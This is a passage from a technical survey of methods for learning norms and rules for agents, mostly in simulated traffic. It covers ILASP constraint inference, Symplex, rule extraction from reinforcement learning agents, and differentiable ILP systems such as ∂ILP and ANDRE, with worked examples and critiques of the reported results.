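| Learned rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents with learned rules had no violations because the forbidden actions were unavailable to them. The learned programs therefore covered every violation the agents could otherwise have committed in these simulations. The programs may still have included unnecessary prohibitions, since an agent with overly strict rules would have no violations either. However, the agents with learned rules needed far fewer episodes to reach a low total cost. This is some evidence that the rules weren't seriously overstrict, because such fast learning would be unlikely if they had blocked useful routes.

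Constraints without rules barely reduced the number of episodes needed, and Baert concludes that the ILP step is essential. The comparison used the same number of repetitions for both methods. This favours rules, because each repetition often adds many forbidden pairs with rules but only roughly one without them. The result shows that generalisation reduces the number of repetitions needed, but not whether constraints without rules would do equally well given enough repetitions.

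### Reusing the rules on another road

Baert reused the rules on a larger road layout that contained both types of junction. There, agents without prior knowledge broke a rule with probability 0.220 in training and 0.024 in testing. Agents given the rules from both original junctions never broke a rule in either phase.

Agents with only some of the rules also did well. The probability of a violation in training was 0.018 with the rules from the junction with lights and 0.004 with those from the other junction. Neither group broke a rule in testing. The second group had few violations even without a rule about red lights, probably because most violations by untrained agents consist of leaving the road, which both sets of rules forbid. If so, the transfer experiment mainly shows that agents can reuse the rule about staying on the road.

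Agents with rules trained faster, but learning the rules took up the time saved. ILASP accounted for most of the running time, especially when the loop was repeated many times. The case for the method therefore depends on preventing violations during training, making the rules readable, and reusing them often enough to justify the time spent learning them.

### Limits of the method

Baert acknowledges that constraint inference has to go through every state-action pair, which is feasible for 250 pairs but not for a city. Sampling trajectories from the nominal policy could replace the full calculation. Baert also acknowledges that someone has to write the background knowledge and choose the possible conditions by hand. The thesis describes the approach as limited to relatively simple environments and turns to decision trees for more complex ones.

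Every version of ILASP that Law and colleagues describe in detail begins by listing all possible rules, so it slows down as the vocabulary grows. A large number of examples is less of a problem. Since many recorded moments are alike, later versions select only the examples they need, which made one version over 100 times faster than its predecessor on tasks with hundreds of examples. A related system, FastLAS, avoids listing every rule by computing a much smaller set guaranteed to contain a best solution. Its first version could not learn recursive rules or invent predicates, but traffic rules like Baert's need neither, so FastLAS might suit them.

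The method also assumes that the experts never break a norm. If one recorded driver runs a red light, that state-action pair becomes a positive example, which ILASP has to permit. *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens) tests a variant that tolerates some violations. It first trains an autoencoder on the states that experts visit. If the nominal policy visits a state that the autoencoder reproduces badly, the experts probably avoided that state, so the method treats it as a likely violation. A second neural network then learns a human-readable rule.

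In their test, agents had to cross an area while avoiding a prohibited region. With fully compliant experts, the learned rule prohibited the region where x < 10.9 and y > 7.6. The overlap between the learned and true regions, divided by their combined area, was 0.86. This figure fell to 0.81 when 10% of the trajectories came from agents that ignored the norm, 0.67 at 20% and 0.40 at 30%. Baert and colleagues consider the method robust up to 20%, but at that level the learned region had expanded to y > 4.4, so the rule forbade a good deal of legal behaviour. At 30%, the region had shrunk to y > 13.8, so the rule permitted many violations. These results come from one simple task, and the tolerable share of violations could be quite different on a real road.

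All these rules concern a single moment. *ILCL* (2025) instead learns logical constraints from demonstrations that follow rules about time.

### Penalties in place of bans

Hard bans can conflict. For example, a car that must always stay on the road and must never drive into a pothole cannot reach its destination if a pothole blocks the whole road. In *Symplex*, Deane and Ray (2025) present a system that replaces such bans with penalties, so that an agent can break one norm when the alternative is worse.

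Symplex uses a loop similar to Baert's. A deep Q-learning agent, which estimates the values of actions with a neural network, finds an action that looks best under its current policy but is missing from the expert trajectories. The ILP system ACUITY generalises this action and the earlier ones into rules. Symplex subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks a rule, with larger penalties for newly learned rules. A user can reject a proposed rule or supply an example that suggests an exception.

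In the case study, which also uses SUMO, the system first learns to stay on the road and not to enter a junction on red. Deane and Ray then provide new expert trajectories from a larger grid with a pothole, and the system learns a rule about avoiding it. The car leaves the road, drives around the pothole and returns.

For example, suppose reaching the goal is worth 10, breaking the older rule about staying on the road has a penalty of 3, and breaking the newer rule about the pothole has a penalty of 5. The detour is then worth 10 − 3 = 7 and driving through the pothole is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the agent takes the detour. If it had learned the rules in the opposite order, the penalties could be reversed, and it would drive through the pothole. The order in which an agent learns two norms is a poor guide to which matters more, although newer rules can be more important than older ones, as when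 a new law replaces an old one.

Penalties also allow violations that are not legitimate exceptions. With a penalty of 3 for leaving the road, the agent would drive across a lawn whenever doing so saved it more than 3, with or without a pothole. The rule `not waved_on` avoids this problem because it forbids going on red unless the agent is waved on. Both kinds of rule are defeasible, but a reader can learn when breaking the default is acceptable only from the rule with a named exception. Deane and Ray suggest that a user could guide ACUITY towards a rule with a named exception for potholes.

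The printed pothole rule may also be wrong. It makes a state-action pair invalid if the car is in front of a pothole in direction D and does not go in direction D. If D is the direction of the pothole, the rule requires the car to drive into it. The rule makes sense only if D is the direction of the detour, but Deane and Ray do not define the pothole predicate.

The evidence for Symplex consists of these learned rules and a diagram of the car's path. Deane and Ray state that user interaction speeds up learning, but they illustrate this with examples of what a user could do. They report no violation rates, learning times or comparison with Baert's method. It is therefore unclear how often the penalties lead to the right exception rather than an ordinary violation.

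In the doctoral thesis *Neurosymbolic learning of constrained behavioural policies through environmental exploration and expert interaction*, Deane describes what Symplex learns as user preferences, whereas the paper with Ray describes it as social norms. The method penalises what the experts avoid, whether they avoid it because it is forbidden or because they dislike it.

Another way to rank rules is to use ILASP's weak constraints, which order answer sets by priority without excluding any. In an example by Law and colleagues, ILASP learns from a traveller's choices that avoiding walks through high-crime areas comes first, taking fewer buses second, and walking shorter distances third. A car could similarly rank avoiding potholes above staying on the road, and both above saving time. No amount of saved time would then justify driving across the lawn. To learn this ranking, however, ILASP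 would need examples that compare two options, such as a driver choosing to leave the road rather than hit a pothole, and recordings of ordinary driving would contain few of these.

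## Extracting rules from trained reinforcement learning agents

An ILP system can also learn from agents trained with reinforcement learning. The designer knows the reward these agents were trained on and can generate as many trajectories as needed. However, the resulting rules summarise the agent's policy, which is what it does in each situation. The agent may act that way because its reward encodes a norm, or simply because the action earns reward.

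### Turning each step into an example

An example for ILASP can consist of a context, a set of included atoms and a set of excluded atoms. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the formal definition. A hypothesis accepts the example if the hypothesis, background knowledge and context together have an answer set that contains every included atom and no excluded atom.

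Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, use this format to summarise policies. For each step, the facts about the state form the context, the action taken is included, and every other action is excluded. The first three traffic pairs would become:

| Pair | Context | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | `at_junction`, `red` | `waits` | `goes` |
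| s2 | `at_junction`, `green` | `goes` | `waits` |
| s3 | `red` | `goes` | `waits` |

If rules may contain "not" before facts about the state, one of the shortest programs that accepts all three is:

```
waits :- at_junction, red.
goes :- green.
goes :- not at_junction.
```

The second rule describes the driver correctly but would be too strict as a norm. Waiting at a green light is permitted, yet the example excludes it because the driver in s2 happened to go. Constraint inference is more selective because it forbids an action only if no expert takes it in that state and an agent unaware of the norms would take it.

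If another driver waits at a green light to let a cyclist pass, the context is the same as in s2, but the included and excluded actions are swapped. Rules that mention only the state produce the same actions for both drivers, so they can't explain both examples. ILASP can still learn if each example has a penalty, because it then minimises program length plus the penalties of unexplained examples. If 95 drivers go at a green light, five wait, and each penalty is 1, `goes :- green.` scores 2 + 5 = 7, while having no rules scores 100. ILASP returns the rule and treats the five who waited as noise, although they did nothing wrong.

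### A driving agent trained with moral values

*Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values* (Veronese, Meli and colleagues, 2023) extracts rules from a simulated car whose reward ranks pedestrians' safety above both passengers' safety and reaching the goal. The car has to avoid two pedestrians and some obstacles on a small grid.

The reward came from a method in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023). Each value has its own reward, which is negative for blameworthy actions and positive for praiseworthy ones. A policy is ethical if it does as well as possible on the most important value, with ties broken by the next value, and so on. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that in any finite MDP there are positive weights for which every policy that maximises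 the weighted sum of rewards is ethical. Their algorithm computes the policies that are optimal for some positive weights and picks the most ethical one. It then uses linear programming to find small weights that make this policy the best.

In the paper's example, a car ranks safety first, comfort second and reaching its destination third. The ethical policy earns 6 for the destination and loses nothing on the other two. A policy that maximises only the destination reward earns 10, but loses 20 on comfort and 7.5 on safety. The algorithm assigns weights of 1 to the destination, 0.75 to comfort and 0.55 to safety. The ethical policy then scores 6, and the destination-only policy scores 10 − 15 − 4.1 = −9.1. Safety has the smallest weight even though it ranks first, because a weight only has to be large enough to prevent violations in this environment. The weights therefore do not reliably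 indicate which value matters most.

To extract rules from the trained car, Veronese and colleagues split each step into two examples, one that only includes the action taken and one that only excludes alternatives. For instance, the car moves fast downwards when an obstacle is one cell to its left, the goal is two cells below and a pedestrian is three cells below. The first example includes moving fast downwards, and the second excludes moving slowly in any direction. Moving fast to the left is not excluded, so a rule that also proposed it would not be penalised at this step.

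From about 36,000 runs, they generated 4,000 examples and learned three rules. With the variables renamed so that D is a direction, G the distance to the goal and P the distance to a pedestrian, the rules are:

```
move_fast(D) :- goal_pos(D,G), G > 1, ped_pos(D,P), P > 2.
move_slow(D) :- goal_pos(D,G), G < 2, ped_pos(D,P), P > 0.
move_slow(D) :- goal_pos(D,G), G > 2, not ped_pos(D,P), distance(P).
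```

Veronese and colleagues conclude that the car learned to put pedestrians' safety before speed. The first rule partly supports this, since the car moves fast only if a pedestrian is more than two cells away. But the rule also requires a pedestrian to be somewhere in the direction of travel. When the way to a distant goal is clear, only the third rule applies, and the car moves slowly. The rules therefore allow the car to move fast only towards pedestrians, which would not be a sensible norm for drivers.

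The third rule seems intended for cases with no pedestrian ahead, but ASP tries each value of P separately, so the condition holds if at least one distance has no pedestrian. With two pedestrians and at least three possible distances, this is always true. The rule therefore proposes moving slowly towards a distant goal even when a pedestrian is in the next cell. The user could fix this by adding a helper predicate that means "some pedestrian is in this direction" and negating that instead.

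The three rules cover about 70% of the examples, but even a program with no rules would cover 50% if half the examples only exclude actions. Such a program produces no actions, so it covers all of those examples.

Veronese and colleagues then let the rules drive the car in 1,000 random scenarios. When no rule applied, the car moved slowly by default.

| Average per scenario | Trained agent | Extracted rules |
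|---|---|---|
| Steps | 5.325 | 4.175 |
| Collisions with obstacles | 0 | 0.33 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 0.077 | 0.07 |

None of the rules covers obstacles, and the car now hit them about once every three scenarios. The rules left out passenger safety, which was part of the original value system. Veronese and colleagues say that without the default action, the rule-driven car avoids pedestrians better than the trained agent. With that action included, the difference is 0.007 collisions per scenario. Given the reported standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is about 0.015, so the two cars were about equally safe for pedestrians.

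This test measures how well the rules work as a policy, but not whether they identify the forbidden actions. Testing that would require a list of state-action pairs that violate the value system.

### A junction, a warehouse and an adversary

The 2026 study covers three simulated domains. In Intersection, a car has to cross a junction among up to 14 other vehicles and can speed up, slow down or keep its speed. It earns reward for driving fast and arriving, and loses 5 for a collision. Under the extracted rules, its speed depends mainly on how far away the crossing vehicles are, and it speeds up only when no vehicle is in the way.

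In the warehouse domain, called RWARE, two agents deliver requested shelves. They can move forward, turn left, turn right, or load and unload a shelf, and they receive a reward of 1 for each delivery. One agent's rules include:

```
right :- V1 >= 1; goal(east,V1); ego(g).
forward :- V1 >= 0; ego(g); agent(east,V1).
```

Here `ego(g)` means that the agent is carrying a requested shelf. Under the first rule, the agent turns right when a delivery point is at least one cell to the east. Under the second, it moves forward when the other agent is to the east at any distance, because `V1 >= 0` is always true. The first rule looks like a sensible strategy, but the second may only reflect a coincidence in how the two agents moved around each other.

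Under another rule, the agent loads when requested shelves are at distance 0 to the east and to the south. Veronese and colleagues explain this as loading a shelf from one cell below, which doesn't match the printed distances or directions. Even short, readable rules are easy to misread when their predicates describe positions.

In Simple Adversary, two "good" agents try to stay near a target landmark and keep an adversary away from it. There are two landmarks, and the adversary does not know which one is the target. A good agent's rules include moving left when the target is within a distance of 15 to the west, and moving down when the adversary is within a distance of 10 to the south.

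### Four measures of extracted rules

Veronese and colleagues propose four measures for such rules. Their main one, the **activation rate**, compares the rules with the agent's actions. For an action a, it is

α(a) = (steps where the agent takes a and the rules produce a) / (steps where the agent takes a).

If an agent loads 20 times and the rules produce `load` in 15 of those states, the activation rate for loading is 15/20, or 75%.

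**Feature coverage** measures how much of a program refers to a feature f:

φ(f) = (conditions that use f) / (all conditions in the rules).

One RWARE agent has two rules for loading, which together contain six conditions, not counting numerical comparisons. Two conditions use `ego`, two use `good_shelf`, one uses `goal` and one uses `agent`, so the coverage of `good_shelf` is 2/6, or 33%.

**Syntactic distance** compares how two programs are written. For an action a, it is

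λ(a) = 1 − (rule bodies for a in both programs) / (rule bodies for a in either program).

If two agents each have two rules for loading and share one of them, there are three different rule bodies in total, so the distance between their rule sets is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Only identical bodies count as shared, so two rules that differ only in whether they require a distance of at most 1 or at most 2 are treated as if they had nothing in common.

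**Semantic distance** compares what the programs produce in the same state c:

δ(c) = 1 − (actions that both programs produce in c) / (actions that either program produces in c).

If one program produces `forward` and `load` and the other produces only `load`, the distance in that state is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. If both produce only `left` in a second state, the distance there is 0, and the average over the two states is 1/4. The paper's formula compares whole answer sets, so if these include the facts about the state, which both programs share, any two programs will look more alike than they do in this calculation.

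### Rules that change during training

In the warehouse, the activation rate of the whole program rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% when the agents' returns levelled off. The rules therefore described the agents better as training progressed, but at least 70% of actions still did not match them.

The exact figure is hard to interpret. Veronese and colleagues define the rate for a whole program as the sum of the rates for its actions. With four actions, this sum could reach 400%, and a sum of 30% would average less than 8% per action. Their definition of the learning task also requires the program to accept every example, which would give each action a rate of 100% on the steps used for learning. ILASP must therefore have left many examples uncovered, unless the rate was measured on different steps.

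Most of the increase came from loading, while the rates for movements hardly changed. Veronese and colleagues attribute this to how specialised each action is. An agent can make three left turns instead of a right turn, but it has no substitute for loading. In Intersection, the rules similarly matched speeding up and slowing down better than keeping a constant speed, which the car does in many different situations.

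The rules for loading also transferred best. Veronese and colleagues took rules from a small warehouse with 32 shelves and two open requests, then tested them on agents in harder versions with 80 shelves, one open request, or both. Activation rates generally fell, especially in the larger warehouse, but the rate for the loading rules stayed high in every version.

To find out which features matter, they also replaced constants at random, for instance changing "carrying a requested shelf" to "carrying another shelf", and measured the activation rate again. In the warehouse, the rate fell most when they changed what the agent was carrying or where the requested shelves were. Changing the other agent's position had the least effect. This test is more informative than feature coverage, because a feature can appear in many rules without affecting what they produce.

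In Simple Adversary, the adversary's activation rates for moving up and down fell to zero during training. The landmarks were often almost level with each other, so the adversary rarely had a reason to move vertically. Someone who assumed that missing behaviour was forbidden could infer a ban on vertical movement, although the agent had only learned a strategy.

Agents with equal returns can also follow different rules. The distances between programs kept changing after returns had levelled off, so an agent's rules could change without visibly affecting its success. The two good agents in Simple Adversary had the same task, yet the semantic distance between them was nearly as large as that between a good agent and the adversary. Veronese and colleagues suggest that the two agents divided the work, for example by covering different landmarks. If one agent always guards the left landmark and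 the other the right, neither is doing anything wrong, and a rule extracted from one should not bind the other.

The warehouse agents' rules came to produce more similar results for every action except turning right, while the syntactic distance between the rules barely fell. Comparing only the wording of the rules would therefore have missed much of the agents' agreement. But agreement does not establish a norm, since both agents may load shelves only because deliveries earn reward.

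### A rule that always fires

The activation rate has a serious flaw, because it counts only the steps where the agent took the action in question. The rule `load.`, for example, has no conditions and so produces `load` in every state, which gives it an activation rate of 100%. A program consisting of `forward.`, `left.`, `right.` and `load.` would score 100% for every action, even though we could learn nothing about the agent from it.

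For example, suppose an agent loads in 50 of 1,000 steps:

| Rule for loading | Steps where it fires | Loads among them | Activation rate | Correct when it fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `load.` | 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 5% |
| A rule with suitable conditions | 45 | 40 | 80% | 89% |

In machine learning terms, the activation rate is recall, and the last column is precision. The useless rule has the higher recall, and only its precision shows that it is useless. Veronese and colleagues say that the activation rate shows the precision of rules, but their formula omits the steps where a rule fires and the agent does something else.

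ILASP would rarely return such a rule, because each example rules out the actions the agent did not take. Suppose a program correctly explains 600 steps in which the agent moves or turns. Adding `load.` would make the program fail on all 600 steps and explain at most 50 others, those in which the agent loads. The encoding therefore penalises rules that fire too often, which the activation rate does not do.

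This protection applies only to the steps used for learning. In a new warehouse, a rule may fire in many states where the agent doesn't load without lowering its activation rate. The transfer result shows that the rules still fire most times agents load, but not that loading is usually right when they fire. Measuring the rules' precision in the new warehouses would settle this.

The test with random constants gives some evidence that the warehouse rules do not always fire. A rule that always fires would keep its rate of 100% whatever the constants, but these rules matched less often after the change. In Simple Adversary, the same test had only a slight effect. Veronese and colleagues take this as evidence that all the features are equally important, but the same result would occur if the rules fired in most states.

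### From what an agent does to what is acceptable

Some methods use extracted rules as advice rather than as norms. *Online inductive learning from answer sets for efficient reinforcement learning exploration* (Veronese, Meli and Farinelli, 2025) ranks an agent's Pac-Man games by return and learns rules from them during training. The rules then make certain moves more likely when the agent explores. *Symbolic Knowledge Transfer for Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) uses rules from small grids to guide agents in larger ones, with a setting for how much to trust them. One such rule is to pick up a key if it has the same colour as a door. An agent that ignores this rule may waste time, but it violates nothing. The method also lets the agent learn to act against the rule if that earns more reward, whereas a norm should be harder to override.

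The Pac-Man study also left the "stop" action out of the learning task because the agent rarely used it. This is reasonable when learning how to win, but a traffic norm may depend on a rare action like stopping.

One way to get from a policy to a norm is to train the agent on a reward known to encode the norm. The method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues makes every optimal policy ethical, so whatever an optimal agent does is acceptable under the chosen values. But the agent may not be optimal, and the car from 2023 did sometimes hit pedestrians. The rules may also misdescribe the agent, as they did when they left out the obstacles. Even accurate rules for an optimal agent would show only that its own actions are acceptable, not that the alternatives are forbidden. For example, a car that always takes the fastest safe route never takes a slower safe one, even though the slower one is allowed.

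This approach is also somewhat circular, because a designer who has already given each blameworthy action a negative reward does not need ILP to discover which actions are blameworthy. The extracted rules are more useful for auditing whether the agent learned to respect the values and in which situations it fails to.

Another way is to train a second agent without the norm and compare the two. For example, an agent trained with a penalty for running red lights might follow `waits :- at_junction, red.`, while an agent trained without it follows `goes :- at_junction.` The two differ in exactly the states where the norm applies. This is constraint inference with trained agents in place of the experts and the nominal policy, with the advantage that the designer can keep the two rewards otherwise identical. The selfish and ethical policies in the example by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues form such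 a pair. Designers could also compare agents that have the same values but rank them differently, since *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the learned behaviour depends on the ranking.

However, not every difference between the two agents would be a norm. The agent that stops at red lights may also choose a route with fewer lights, although no norm requires that. Distinguishing norms from other differences requires a further check, such as testing whether the agent loses ethical reward when forced to take the other route.

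The comparison also needs a baseline, because agents with the same reward can behave differently for no moral reason. A designer could train several agents with the norm and several without it, then look for states where the differences between the groups are larger than those within each group. Comparing only one agent from each group could be misleading. In Simple Adversary, two agents on the same side differed almost as much as opponents. Neither the driving study nor the 2026 study compares agents trained with and without a norm, so their rules only summarise policies.

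## Differentiable rule learning

Popper and ILASP either include a rule in a program or leave it out. Differentiable ILP instead gives every candidate rule a numerical weight, runs all the candidates together, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks. It can therefore learn from uncertain facts and from data with some wrong labels. However, training produces a blend of rules, which someone has to turn into definite rules before people can read it as a norm.

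### How ∂ILP learns a program

Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, introduced the system ∂ILP (∂ is the symbol for a derivative). Its user supplies background facts, positive and negative examples, and a template for each rule. A template states how many extra variables the rule may have and whether its body may use invented predicates. ∂ILP then generates every clause that fits the template. Each clause has exactly two conditions, so the red-light norm needs an invented predicate, here `p`:

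`forbidden(X) :- at_junction(X), p(X).`
`p(X) :- red(X), goes(X).`

With the seven traffic predicates and no extra variables, 28 clauses could define `p`, and eight could define `forbidden` using `p`. These combine into 8 × 28 = 224 programs, but ∂ILP needs only 8 + 28 = 36 weights to cover them.

For each predicate, a function called softmax turns the weights w of the candidate clauses into shares that add up to 1:

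share(c) = exp(w_c) / (sum of exp(w) over all candidates).

If the user allows two clauses to define a predicate, each possible pair of clauses has its own weight. Evans and Grefenstette first tried giving each clause its own weight, but training got stuck on harder tasks.

∂ILP also gives every possible fact a value between 0 and 1. Background facts start at 1 and all others at 0. The system then carries out a fixed number of deduction steps:

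1. For each clause, it multiplies the values of the two conditions. If several substitutions lead to the same conclusion, it keeps the highest product. For a pair of clauses, it keeps the higher of the two results.
2. It averages the results of all the candidates, weighted by their shares, to get a new value b.
3. It combines b with the fact's previous value a as a + b − ab, which always stays between 0 and 1.

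After the last step, ∂ILP compares the value v of each example with its label λ, which is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The cross-entropy loss for one example is

loss = −λ ln(v) − (1 − λ) ln(1 − v).

Gradient descent calculates how the average loss would change with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Training starts from random weights and repeats this 6,000 times. ∂ILP then returns every clause with a share above 0.1, a threshold that Evans and Grefenstette describe as arbitrary.

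### One step on the traffic example

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the user supplies `goes_on_red` as a ready-made predicate and there are only two candidates:

- Clause A, with weight 1: `forbidden(X) :- at_junction(X), goes_on_red(X).`
- Clause B, with weight 0: `forbidden(X) :- at_junction(X), raining(X).`

The share of A is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.73, and the share of B is 0.27. In s4, a car runs a red light on a dry day, so A gives 1 and B gives 0. After one deduction step, the degree to which s4 counts as forbidden is

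0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0 = 0.73.

For s5, which happened in the rain, both clauses give 1, so the degree is 1. The three permitted pairs get 0.

Only s4 still contributes to the loss, adding −ln(0.73) ≈ 0.31. The derivative of this loss is −0.27 for A's weight and +0.27 for B's. One gradient descent step of size 0.5 raises A's weight to 1.13 and lowers B's to −0.13. The shares become 0.78 and 0.22, so s4 now counts as forbidden to degree 0.78.

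The share of A has risen although the evidence is the same five pairs, so it depends partly on how long training has lasted and isn't the probability that A is a norm. The degree for s4 also depends on the number of deduction steps. A second step would derive the same conclusion again and raise the value from 0.73 to 0.73 + 0.73 − 0.53 = 0.93 without any new information.

The loss does not rule out every coincidental rule either. If the template allows two clauses for `forbidden`, the rules about blue cars and rain also fit all five pairs. Unlike minimum description length, the loss does not penalise program size, so the learned program may depend on the random starting weights.

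### Results and limits in 2017

Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP on 20 small tasks about numbers, lists, families and graphs. It solved all 20, while Metagol solved 17 and ran out of time on the rest. However, ∂ILP's success often depended on the starting weights. Across 200 runs per task, it succeeded every time on 11 tasks, but in only 10% of runs when learning which numbers are divisible by three. Evans and Grefenstette suggest running the system many times and keeping the program with the lowest training loss. This would not rule out the program about blue cars and rain, which can reach as low a loss as the norm.

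∂ILP accepts only predicates with at most two arguments. Its clauses cannot contain "not", so the exception in s6 again needs a ready-made negative predicate. Memory is a more serious limit. The largest part of the calculation stores

3 × (possible facts) × (constants) × (pairs of clauses)

numbers, where constants are the individual things in the data, such as vehicles or moments. With two-argument predicates, the number of possible facts grows with the square of the number of constants. In one of Evans and Grefenstette's examples, which has a single background predicate, two templates generate 8 and 58 clauses, or 464 pairs. At four bytes per number, 100 constants would then require about 11 gigabytes, and 1,000 constants about 11,000. A user could reduce this by dividing a traffic log into separate scenes, because ∂ILP can train on many small sets of facts in turn.

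To test tolerance of errors, they randomly switched a share of the examples between positive and negative. The table shows the mean squared error on new examples.

| Task | 10% wrong labels | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected edge | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| Member of a list | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| Less than | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| Connectedness | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.250 |
| Son | 0.065 | 0.171 | 0.400 |
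| Predecessor | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.425 |

With 30% of the labels wrong, ∂ILP did no better on three of the six tasks than always answering 0.5, which would give an error of 0.25.

This tolerance was then the main argument for differentiable ILP, but symbolic systems soon matched it. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* reports that, on many datasets, ILASP3 was more accurate than earlier systems, including a differentiable one. MaxSynth, the later version of Popper, also tolerates wrong labels.

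Errors in a traffic log would also be less random than in this test, because most would be violations that nobody noticed. If observers miss three in ten drivers who run a red light, the loss is lowest when running a red light counts as forbidden to degree 0.7. A learner that fits the data perfectly would therefore learn how often observers notice violations, even though running a red light is always forbidden.

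Another advantage of ∂ILP is that it can use uncertain facts. If an image classifier gives a red light a value of 0.8, ∂ILP can use that number directly, without a threshold that makes the light either red or not. Evans and Grefenstette connected ∂ILP to a classifier for handwritten digits, and it learned rules for properties such as "even". When they trained part of the classifier together with the rules, the symbols sometimes changed meaning. In one run, the image of each digit n came to stand for 9 − n, and the program gave correct answers by reversing the order of the numbers. A traffic system trained this way could attach the symbol `red` to green lights and still predict violations correctly, but its rules would appear to state the opposite of the actual norm.

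### Longer rules, exceptions and raw recordings

Later systems avoid giving a weight to every complete clause. *Differentiable Logic Machines* (Zimmer, Feng and colleagues, 2021) puts weights on individual predicates, which made the method scale much better. *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) also does without rule templates. For each predicate, it learns three weights, the shares given to including the predicate in the rule, negating it and leaving it out. With the seven traffic predicates and `waved_on`, 24 weights cover 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules, including the red-light norm with the exception `not waved_on`.

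ANDRE also combines a rule's conditions differently. ∂ILP multiplies their values, so a rule with three conditions, each with a value of 0.8, would get 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. Long rules therefore look doubtful even when each condition is fairly certain. ANDRE takes a weighted average in which low values count most, so the result is close to the lowest value, here 0.8. When multiplication replaced the weighted average, ANDRE's mean accuracy on artificial data fell from 0.92 to 0.76.

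Sharifi and colleagues tested ANDRE with 5% to 45% of labels flipped, depending on the rule. Its average accuracy was 0.71 to 0.75 on three target rules, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 for DFORL, an earlier differentiable system. Across these tests, ANDRE recovered only 9 of the 14 correct rules, even though the data came from short rules over at most nine predicates. ANDRE also has to convert relations into a table before training, and Sharifi and colleagues say it may perform poorly on deeply nested rules.

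Many differentiable systems learn only chain-shaped rules, such as the rule for `grandparent`. *GLIDR* (2025) learns rules with branches and cycles, which would suit a norm that depends on both the vehicle ahead and the vehicle on the right. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) learns directly from sequences, using groups of similar segments as predicates. This could remove the need to write a map from recordings to facts, but someone would still have to work out what each group means. The published results described here include no tests of these two systems or ANDRE on norms.

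### Networks that learn norms

In an early experiment, reported in *Learning and Reasoning about Norms using Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2012), Boella, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues translated the rules of RoboCup, a robot football competition, into a neural network, then trained it on situations labelled with the correct obligations. The network's inputs describe the situation, each hidden unit represents a rule, and the outputs are obligations and prohibitions.

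Some of these norms apply only after another norm has failed. For instance, a robot must not hit an opponent, but if a collision is unavoidable, it must minimise the impact. Boella and colleagues removed the priorities that decide between such obligations and trained the network to recover them. On three norms of this type, the network gave the right obligation in 95%, 93% and 87% of test cases.

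Learning missing rules was much harder. When the network started with 20 of the 29 rules, it got every output right in only 5.4% of cases, compared with 5.1% for an ordinary network that started with none. Its accuracy rose to 91% when it already had most of the rules. Boella and colleagues did not extract rules from the trained network, so anything new it learned remained in the weights, where people could not read it.

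In the 2023 workshop study by Baert and colleagues, an autoencoder gives high scores to states that experts seem to avoid. A three-layer rule network then learns a readable rule that predicts these scores from the coordinates x and y. The first layer divides the area with straight lines, such as x = 10.9, and gives each state a value between 0 and 1 for each line. The second combines these values with a weighted "and", and the third combines those results with a weighted "or". From compliant experts, the network learned the rule x < 10.9 and y > 7.6, which uses only two of the ten available lines and one of the 25 available combinations.

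The high scores can only come from states along the routes in the data, mainly the nominal policy's shortcut through the forbidden region. The rule extends the prohibition to the whole upper-left area, including places that neither the experts nor the nominal agents had much reason to visit. This worked because the forbidden region had nearly the same simple shape as the area the rule covers. In a different layout, the same extension could forbid harmless areas.

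When 10% of the demonstrators ignored the norm, the rule was still similar (x < 11 and y > 6.2), but at 30% the overlap with the true region had fallen from 0.86 to 0.40. The likely reason is that as more demonstrators take the shortcut, the autoencoder learns to reproduce states on it, which weakens the evidence for a prohibition. The method cannot distinguish 30% of people breaking a norm from 30% taking a legal route that most others dislike.

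### Policies made of weighted rules

Weighted rules can also control an agent directly. Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, trained such rules on reward instead of labelled examples. The agent chooses actions with probabilities based on the values the rules give them, and training increases the weights of rules that lead to higher returns.

In one task, an agent starts at the bottom left of a 5-by-5 grid and has to reach the bottom right. The cells between them are a cliff. Falling off costs 1, reaching the goal earns 1, and every other step costs 0.02. The agent learned these rules:

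| Rule in words | Share |
|---|---|
| Go up on the bottom row | 0.982 |
| Go right anywhere above the bottom row | 0.990 |
| Go down at the right edge (two equivalent versions) | 0.561 and 0.411 |
| Go left if a number is its own successor | 0.653 |

The condition for going left is never true, so the agent has learned not to go left. Going left only wastes time, so this is not a prohibition, though a reader might take it for one. Falling off the cliff is the closest thing to a violation here, but it appears in none of the rules. The agent has no predicate for the cliff and follows a route that avoids it. A reader can't tell from the rules whether falling carries a penalty. If falling only ended the game, the same route would still be best, because only the goal earns a reward.

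The rules work well as a strategy. The agent's average return was 0.862, close to the maximum of 0.880, and it scored 0.824 on a 7-by-7 grid without retraining. An ordinary neural network scored 0.877 on the original grid but −1.122 on the larger one.

*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) presents NUDGE, which uses a trained neural agent to select candidate rules. NUDGE starts with simple rules, adds conditions, and keeps the rules whose actions best match the neural agent's. Reinforcement learning then sets the rules' weights. In a game where the player must fetch a key and avoid an enemy, one rule is to jump when the enemy is close. Delfosse and colleagues phrase this as what the agent "should" do, but they use the word to give advice about how to win the game.

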